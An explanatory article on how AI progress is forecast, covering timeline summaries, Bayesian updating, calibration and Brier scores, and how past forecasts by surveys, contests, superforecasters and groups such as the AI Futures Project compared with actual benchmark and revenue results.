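# Forecasting AI progress: common errors, and how far to move on new evidence

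## What an AI forecast states and what it means to update it

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach stated levels of ability, and what will follow. The best-known type of forecast is the AI timeline, which estimates when AI will reach a given capability, such as doing all the programming at a software company. Academic surveys, public prediction sites, AI companies and small research groups all publish timelines, and people use them to decide what to work on. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, explains that with five years to go, safety measures that people can put in place quickly matter most, while fifty years would leave room for slow theoretical research.

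AI forecasters disagree with one another by decades, and some have moved their own forecasts by decades. Much of their argument is about how far to move, such as whether a startling report should shift a forecast by a month or by three years. Following that argument takes a little probability and some vocabulary.

### A spread of dates

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. For example, someone with a credence of 20% that some AI company will have an automated coder by the end of 2028 thinks the claim is four times as likely to be false as true. An automated coder here means an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

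A credence covers only one deadline, so a timeline needs a credence for every deadline. It is natural to write a timeline as a list of years with a probability beside each. The forecaster behind this list is fictional.

| Arrival of the automated coder | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 20% | 35% |
| 2029 | 14% | 49% |
| 2030 | 11% | 60% |
| 2031 | 8% | 68% |
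| 2032 | 7% | 75% |
| 2033–2042 | 15% | 90% |
| 2043–2062 | 10% | 100% |

If a journalist asks this forecaster for a single date, the forecaster can honestly give at least three. The mode is the most likely single year, 2028. (The row for 2033–2042 holds 15%, but that is only 1.5% a year over ten years.) The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, which is early in 2030, when the running total passes 50%. The mean is the average of all the years weighted by their probabilities, about 2033 if the last two rows are counted as 2038 and 2053. These dates span five years even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same in each case.

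The mode, median and mean differ because the distribution is skewed. The event cannot happen in the past, but it can happen very late, so the probabilities bunch up on the left and trail off in a long tail on the right. The mean is the most sensitive to that tail. Moving the last 10% of the probability from around 2053 to around 2103 raises the mean to about 2038 but leaves the mode and median unchanged. If even 1% goes to "never", the mean is undefined, which is a good reason to report medians. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, told a reader that one cause of the long tail is that computing power and the human workforce will grow more slowly further out. Evidence for a later date therefore also spreads the uncertainty over more years and can leave a forecaster less sure than before.

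Confusing these summaries has caused trouble. In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. By then its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), a blog post by one of his co-authors, explains that the scenario kept the 2027 date because that was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been annoying. Others on the team had later medians, and the post suggests reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning faster than about four in five outcomes.

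Nine months later the group had a new model and new forecasts, which the press reported as a postponement of the apocalypse. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that several newspapers, including the Guardian, mistakenly compared the old mode, 2027, with the new model's output, and that the Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. His median for AGI (here, AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all mental work) had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, about two and a half years if 2028 means the middle of that year. Counting from 2027 overstates the change by a year. The group conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Its members can also be imprecise about the distinction in speech. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author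 Eli Lifland said that the scenario followed what the team thought most likely, and that one could debate whether, for dates, this meant the median or the mode.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

An update is a change a person makes to a credence or forecast because of new evidence or new thinking. A reader can measure an update by comparing the same summary number for the same milestone at two times. For example, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

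How big should an update be? Where new evidence prompts it, the size follows from arithmetic once the forecaster has answered two questions. How probable was this evidence if the claim is true, and how probable was it if the claim is false? The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an automated coder will exist by the end of 2028, so her odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A company then announces that AI now does nearly all its programming. She judges that an announcement like this had a 60% chance of appearing if an automated coder will exist by that date, and a 15% chance if it won't. The ratio of these two chances, called the likelihood ratio,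 is 60/15, or 4. Multiplying her odds of 1 to 4 by 4 gives 1 to 1, so she should now put the probability at 50%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 imaginary worlds, the claim is true in 20, and the announcement occurs in 12 of those. The claim is false in the other 80, and the announcement occurs in 15% of those, which is also 12. The announcement therefore occurs in 24 worlds, and the claim is true in half of them. The lack of an announcement would also have been evidence. There is no announcement in 8 of the worlds where the claim is true and 68 of those where it is false, so credence would fall to between 10% and 11%.

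An impressive demonstration that was equally probable whether the claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's forecast. The effect of evidence also depends heavily on the starting probability. A likelihood ratio of 4 takes a sceptic from 1% to about 4% and a believer from 80% to about 94%, so two people can agree on the strength of a report and still be far apart after reading it. The rule can also be applied in reverse to check someone else's update. Anyone who goes from 20% to 90% on a single report has treated it as 36 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

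To update a whole timeline, the forecaster multiplies each row by the probability of the evidence given that arrival date, then rescales the rows to total 100%. Suppose a report is twice as probable if the automated coder arrives by the end of 2029 as it is if the coder arrives later. In the table above, the combined weight of the first three rows doubles from 49 to 98, and the others stay at 51. After rescaling, the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 rises from 49% to 66%, and the median moves about a year earlier, to early 2029. Time passing without an arrival is also evidence. If 2027 ends without an automated coder, the first row drops to zero, the other rows scale up, and the median moves from early 2030 to autumn 2030, even without other evidence.

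Few forecasters work row by row like this, and many updates involve no new observation. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, which the AI Futures Project attributes partly to corrections in its own model. Bayes' rule is hard to apply to such corrections because they have no obvious likelihood ratio.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Scoring probability forecasts takes more than counting correct answers, because a probability can be wrong by degree. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 80% of the claims they put at 80% come true. The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who always says 50%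 scores 0.25.

Here are two fictional forecasters who faced the same three questions about the coming year.

| Question | Happened? | Cautious forecaster | Squared gap | Bold forecaster | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model tops a given benchmark | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| A given company gives away its best model | No | 30% | 0.09 | 0% | 0 |
| A given AI bill becomes law | No | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1 |
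| **Brier score (average)** | | | **0.16** | | **0.33** |

Both forecasters leaned the same way on every question, and the wrong way on the last. The bold forecaster scored worse than someone who says 50% every time, because squaring the errors makes a confident miss count heavily.

Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's calibration. Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. If 30% of the events in some set happen, a person who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint about which ones to expect. Their Brier score is 0.21, and only someone who can tell the likely events from the unlikely ones will beat it by much.

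These tools work poorly for AI timelines. The automated coder will arrive at most once, and an arrival in 2034 would not prove the forecaster in the first table wrong, because she gave a 25% probability to dates after 2032. Evidence about her skill has to come from many shorter-term questions, such as what benchmark scores will be at the end of each year.

### Inside view and outside view

An inside view is a forecast that a person bases on her own model of how something works. An outside view is based on similar past cases or on what other people believe. CeSIA describes a simple way to use past cases, which is to find three to five comparable episodes (forecasters call this set a reference class) and take their average as a baseline. To guess how quickly a safe AI capability might become dangerous, for instance, it proposes looking at how long nuclear technology took to pass into military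 use, and how long the gene-editing tool CRISPR took to spread from the laboratory to places that needed safety rules.

People use the phrase "outside view" for much more than reference classes. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, listed the uses he remembered from hundreds of conversations. They included reference classes, extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. His list for "inside view" was nearly as mixed, ranging from detailed causal models to deference to a trusted few. Ajeya Cotra's well-known timelines model appeared on both lists.

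Research on forecasting supports the use of reference classes. Kokotajlo objected that people who say "on the outside view, this is unlikely" benefit from that support even when they have only a feeling and no dataset. He wanted people to stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and name their method instead. One reviewer found this far too absolute, because people also misuse the word "truth" and nobody proposes to drop it. The reviewer would only ask speakers to be more specific. Another reader kept both terms, using "outside view" for reasoning from patterns and "inside view" for reasoning from mechanisms.

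The reviewer's milder remedy is for anyone who uses the phrase "the outside view" to say whether they mean past cases or other people's opinions. This deals with the worst of the confusion. Suppose that 2 of 20 comparable technologies arrived within three years of a similar stage, and that five experts give an average probability of 40% for arrival within three years. "The outside view" is then 10% or 40%, depending on the speaker.

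A related term, the independent impression, means what a person would believe if she gave no weight to others' disagreement. Published forecasts usually reflect more than that. In April 2025 two versions of the AI Futures Project's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone much like the automated coder. Lifland's own median was 2030. According to the AI Futures Project, he chose a later date because the model might rest on a confusion or leave something out, and because other rules of thumb pointed to later dates. The group calls the adjusted figure an "all-things-considered" forecast. In 2021, when his median was 2060, Lifland had been correcting for a suspected bias, because he assumed that AI safety attracts people inclined to expect AI soon. That correction would also have passed for an outside view by Kokotajlo's list.

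### Two senses of "update all the way"

Some writers on AI risk advise others to "update all the way". The phrase has two meanings, and each requires a different change to a forecast.

In one sense, updating all the way means taking a single signal at face value and moving at once to wherever it seems to point. One such signal is a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. At 80% success, *We need Git for AI Timelines* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 70 minutes, assumes about 240 minutes for the newer Claude Mythos, and calculates that the horizon is doubling every 34 to 40 days. If it kept doubling every 40 days for a year, a four-hour horizon would grow to more than 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. A forecaster who updated all the way would rewrite her whole timeline because of one assumed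 result.

The temptation is strong in AI because news arrives fast and much of the best evidence is inside companies that outsiders seldom get to examine. When outsiders do get access, their findings can seem conclusive. On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent research organisation, published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. Lifland then moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher (an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI) from about 2030 to 2027. His group said the report was the largest of many influences. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in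 *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), agreed with the direction of such changes but worried that some people were moving too far too fast.

In the other sense, the signal is a trend in one's own beliefs. Suppose someone's credence in a claim was 5% three years ago, then 10%, then 20%, and is now 40%. The advice is to move today to the credence the trend is heading toward. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* reports this complaint from rationalists, members of a community that tries to reason by the rules of probability, about people who grow a little more worried about AI each year. The post suggests that the advice may come from conservation of expected evidence, the rule that today's credence must equal the average of the credences one might hold later, weighted by their probability.

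Anyone who has forecast AI for long may recognise this pattern. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020, 2029 in 2021 and 2027 at the end of 2022. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 through 2050, 2038, 2035 and 2032 to 2031 in April 2025. Both medians moved back to later dates during 2025, but a forecaster in the middle of such a run has some reason to feel that she already knows which way her next revision will go. Pride can also lead forecasters to revise in small steps. Rationalists warn against fighting a rearguard action against the truth, in which a person concedes a little at a time and never admits that the original position was wrong.

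In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described feeling the same pull. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the newest ones, as if he had never really believed his own forecast. He thought that people who can already see what they are going to learn should learn it now. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), similarly told readers of the METR report that a major update in response to it was probably wise, but also showed that their earlier estimate had been a mistake.

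## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

For most of the field's history, AI forecasters expected too much too soon. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, suggested that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Since 2021, most of the large misses have been underestimates, at least on tests of ability. Moving every AI forecast earlier in response would be a big update, which is a reason to examine the misses closely first.

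### Early predictions

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Their paper, *How We're Predicting AI*, found that the experts contradicted one another and that many people, whenever they were writing, predicted AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Any such prediction made before 1987 had failed by the time the paper came out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this pattern as "moving horizon" bias but cautions that the evidence for it comes from a limited dataset.

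Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also claimed that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which would suggest that AI researchers know nothing useful about the date. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this mistaken claim to the way they had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used five well-known predictions as case studies, including the Dartmouth proposal and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. When Armstrong announced the paper, the lessons he listed included that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement.

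Forecasts have sometimes moved later over time. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the average dates from surveys about human-level AI had done so since 2016, with most falling between 2040 and 2070.

The first careful scoring of short-term AI forecasts gave weak evidence in the same direction. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, scored forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions into a community forecast. He used the community forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. For 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, the median forecasts implied that 17 or 18 would happen, and 11 did.

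If the forecasts were right and the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer was about 2.5%. When Dillon used the forecasts of more cautious users (those at the 25th percentile), it rose to 25%. He also doubted that the questions were independent, because a general slowdown in AI would affect many of them at once. Some developments failed to happen for mundane reasons. Nobody appeared to have attempted one of them, and for another, a team had met the technical target but had not made the journal submission that the question required. On 16 questions that asked for a number, progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight. Dillon called all this weak evidence that the community expected too much progress.

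His sample was small, and most of the questions were short-term. The yes-or-no questions lasted a median of 77 days. A later Metaculus review, *Exploring Metaculus’s AI track record*, covered 152 resolved AI questions and found that the community's forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. So the forecasts were informative, even if they tended to predict slightly faster progress than occurred.

### The benchmark contests of 2021 and 2022

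A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group launched a contest to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. It ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

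| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise about 6 points from 6.9%, but it rose 43 points, to 50.3%. Steinhardt had thought their forecasts too aggressive. He also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast, which put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile for 2026, four years after that score was actually reached. Eli Lifland, later a co-author of AI 2027, had also forecast MATH for 2022, and he judged afterwards that the result was very probably above his 95th percentile.

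However, the record MATH result came out on the day the question closed, when Google's Minerva model raised the best score from about 7% to 50%. Had the deadline been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and forecasters would have appeared to expect too much progress in mathematics. They would still have been badly wrong about how soon a large jump could come, but nobody would have known it for another year.

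Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and reviewed them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, was at his 41st percentile, meaning that he had given a 41% probability to a lower score. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. He had expected slightly too much on MATH and slightly too little on MMLU. His reasoning was weaker than his forecasts, because he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. The Metaculus community did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Their median had been 72.5%, although Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing systems would already give about 74%.

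AI researchers surveyed about real tasks also underestimated progress in language. In 2023 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence compared two surveys by Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts. The researchers who answered in 2016 had been reasonably well calibrated, but they overestimated progress in game-playing and robotics and underestimated it in language and programming. Those who answered in mid-2022 thought it would take years for AI to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months.

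### A tournament and a panel

In 2022, 169 people made forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and the rest were superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI.

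| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, though, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Equipment for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured a thirtieth of the superforecasters' median forecast.

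Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but even it did not clearly beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which simple rules predict well. It also found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so readers can't use the scores to judge whether the worried or the relaxed participants are right about 2100.

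The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

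This apparent five-year error is based on very few problems. A reader of the post pointed out that the set contained 15 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so a forecast of 14% means about two problems. The earlier leading models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before it closed METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. Most of the progress that the panel expected over about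 eight months had arrived within three weeks. By this time the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts on every question. Their median year for a horizon of eight hours at 80% success was 2028, while the experts' was 2030.

### Benjamin Todd's scoring

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared his own and other people's forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd has some stake in the answer because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he is frank about his own errors.

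His worst benchmark miss was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In August 2025 he forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026. He gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% for GPT-5.2. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may account for some of the difference, but both figures are above his forecast.

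Todd did better on time horizons, where he forecast 6 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 and considers that on track. Most people's revenue forecasts were too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for all the leading AI companies may prove too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by now.

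Todd says his forecasts were too slow because he did not know in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misread what small gains in percentage scores meant.

The most striking miss may be in mathematics, but it is too early to score. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Nobody has formally validated the proof, and Todd thinks validation could take several years. He had given a 7% chance to such a solution by December 2027. If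 the proof stands, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. If the proof fails and no other solution arrives in time, the forecast scores 0.005.

The researchers' median also doesn't show how much people who follow AI closely disagree. In a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites, a quarter of the experts thought it 81% likely that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter thought it only 30% likely.

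### Forecasts that were too fast

People who expected very fast progress have a better recent record than their critics predicted, but they have also overshot. According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that a reader would have done well to take "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". By this rule, a claim made in January 2026 about July 2026 could come true as late as July 2027 and still count as a small miss. That is generous, because taking three times as long makes a big difference to a plan that depends on the date.

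Many of the best-known claims are also hard to score. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, includes a claim by the AI risk campaigner Anthony Aguirre that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. No event in 2026 or 2027 could clearly prove him wrong. The journalist Kevin Roose expected an AI company to claim it had created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. This is easier to check, but it concerns what companies will announce rather than what their systems can do.

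AI 2027 is a much more useful test because it makes many numerical predictions. In early 2026 its authors checked its predictions for 2025 by estimating how fast each quantity was moving compared with the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The scenario had the leading company reaching a value of $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it in October. The authors also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

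The 65% figure depends a good deal on the group's choice to average by category, which it made so that the seven predictions about computing power would not dominate. Giving each of the 15 predictions equal weight produces a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Time horizons were harder to grade because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was running at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace the group's model actually implied.

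By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts on this basis. He notes that it predicted the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. A pace below 100% doesn't refute the beliefs of AI 2027's authors, because the scenario was faster than most of them expected. It does show that AI progress has so far been slower than one of the fastest detailed forecasts and faster than almost all the others.

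Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected formal forecasts for the year from a larger group with similar views. Half of the 421 people surveyed expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the group's median forecasts with the results. In the table, the starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024.

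| Question | Starting level | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
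| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, the benchmark on which Todd was far off. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than his forecast for the end of 2026. Their accuracy was partly due to timing. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was below the 24% o3 had already scored by the end of 2024. Those who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

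Forecasters underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But even tripling the up-to-date figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew almost fivefold. Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate overall than people who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute had found a similar result for beliefs about long-term risk.

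### Ranges that were too narrow

Forecasters can also be too sure of their predictions, whether those turn out too high or too low. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for a 90% range, which is a range the reader thinks is 90% likely to contain the answer. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a major programming contest.

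It is too early to know the answers, but Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, could still grade the 90% ranges that readers gave. On the programming question, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer falls inside more than half of them. If the readers had been well calibrated, about 90% of the ranges would contain the answer. Any reader could have been sure of including it by answering "between 0% and 100%". Carlini saw overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who thought AI was a passing fad.

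Dillon had found the same problem on Metaculus. The community's middle 50% ranges should have contained the result on about eight of his 16 numerical questions, but they did so on only two. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated ranges would contain two or fewer results only about once in 500 tries.

A wider range can help even when the central forecast stays the same. In 2022, Steinhardt and the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had nearly the same median forecast for the MATH benchmark in 2024, 80.7% and 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A year later, the Metaculus community gave a 7% chance of a result above his 95th percentile and a 15% chance of one above theirs. Ideally, the chance of a result above a 95th percentile would be 5%.

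### Should forecasters add speed?

Past errors give a reasonable case for raising benchmark forecasts. General panels underestimated progress in language and mathematics in 2021, 2022 and 2025, and some had evidence that they might do so. One participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's MATH result as a reason not to underestimate future progress, yet the superforecasters still gave only a 9.3% probability to the MATH score that followed. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January 2026 forecast of time horizons that already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

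But there were fewer independent misses than there seem to be. MATH and MMLU supplied the big surprises in Steinhardt's first contest and two of the four AI surprises in the tournament. The same few language models also set records on many benchmarks at once. The superforecasters gave the four outcomes in the tournament probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four outcomes was about 1 in 32,000, which would be strong evidence that the superforecasters' whole picture of AI was wrong. If the four outcomes tended to happen together, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43. That is still a bad miss, but bad luck is a much more plausible explanation. The true chance is somewhere in between, probably nearer 1 in 43. Todd's misses also have a common cause, since he blames much of his slowness on one judgement about whether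 the trend of 2024 would continue.

Selection can reverse the apparent direction of the error. A question about when something will happen stays open until it happens, so the settled questions are mostly those whose events came early. Dillon looked at 41 such questions on Metaculus. Seven had been settled, and six of those events came earlier than the community's median, which on its own would suggest that the forecasters expected events much too late. When Dillon included the open questions, he found five events that the community had thought at least 75% likely to have happened already, and only two of them had.

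Benchmark questions have a similar problem, because people write them about tests that current systems fail and that companies are trying to pass. If the best score on a new test is 7%, it can rise much further than it can fall. Tests that nobody works on attract few questions. In Steinhardt's contest, progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which measured resistance to deliberately misleading images, a property that also matters for safety.

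Forecasts about the wider world have been too high on some measures and too low on others. An analysis on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that participants in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, counts of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. In the more recent forecasts, revenue grew faster than expected, public concern grew more slowly, and GDP and employment were roughly as expected. Moving every forecast earlier because of results on the MATH benchmark would have improved the revenue forecasts but worsened the employment ones.

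Applying a correction from other forecasts to AGI is harder still. Suppose that in October 2026 a forecaster's median for AGI is 14 years away, in 2040. On FrontierMath, AI systems took 13 months to nearly reach a score that Todd had expected to take over five years, so progress was about five times as fast as he forecast. Dividing her 14 years by five moves her median to 2029. A correction based on AI 2027 would move it later instead. If progress runs at 70% to 90% of the pace she expects, her 14 years become 16 to 20, and her median moves to between 2042 and 2046. Neither calculation is sound, because each assumes that her forecast has the same error as someone else's forecast of something else.

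She can correct for past errors more safely when the new question resembles the ones forecasters got wrong. To forecast next year's score on a mathematics or programming benchmark, she could start from the recent trend, which the tournament's forecasters failed to beat, and go above a general panel's median if the trend does. She should also make her range wider than feels natural, especially on the high side. For AGI, the benchmark misses justify a modest shift towards earlier dates. The shift should be smaller if she already raised her forecasts after the surprises of 2022 or 2025, because she would otherwise correct for the same mistake twice.

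## Fixing the question before forecasting

Two people can agree about everything that will happen in AI over the next thirty years and still publish AGI dates decades apart because they define "AGI" differently. A reader needs to know both definitions before comparing the forecasts.

### The milestones in use

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones in order, including the automated coder, the superhuman AI researcher, and then Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. The group's members use "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

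The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI differently. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

Metaculus has two AGI questions, one about "weakly general AI" and a stricter one about the "first general AI system", which includes a robotics test. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, criticises the stricter definition as too strict in some ways and too loose in others. Robotics is lagging, so AI might do remote jobs or help with science before it meets the definition. But the definition leaves out long projects and original scientific ideas, so an AI could also meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

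Anthropic predicts "powerful AI", which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The Metaculus dates below come from the site's list of questions.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Median mid-2028 | April 2026 |
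| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | November 2026 |
| AI that can automate all white-collar work | AI Futures Project | 35% to 65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus community | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus community | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
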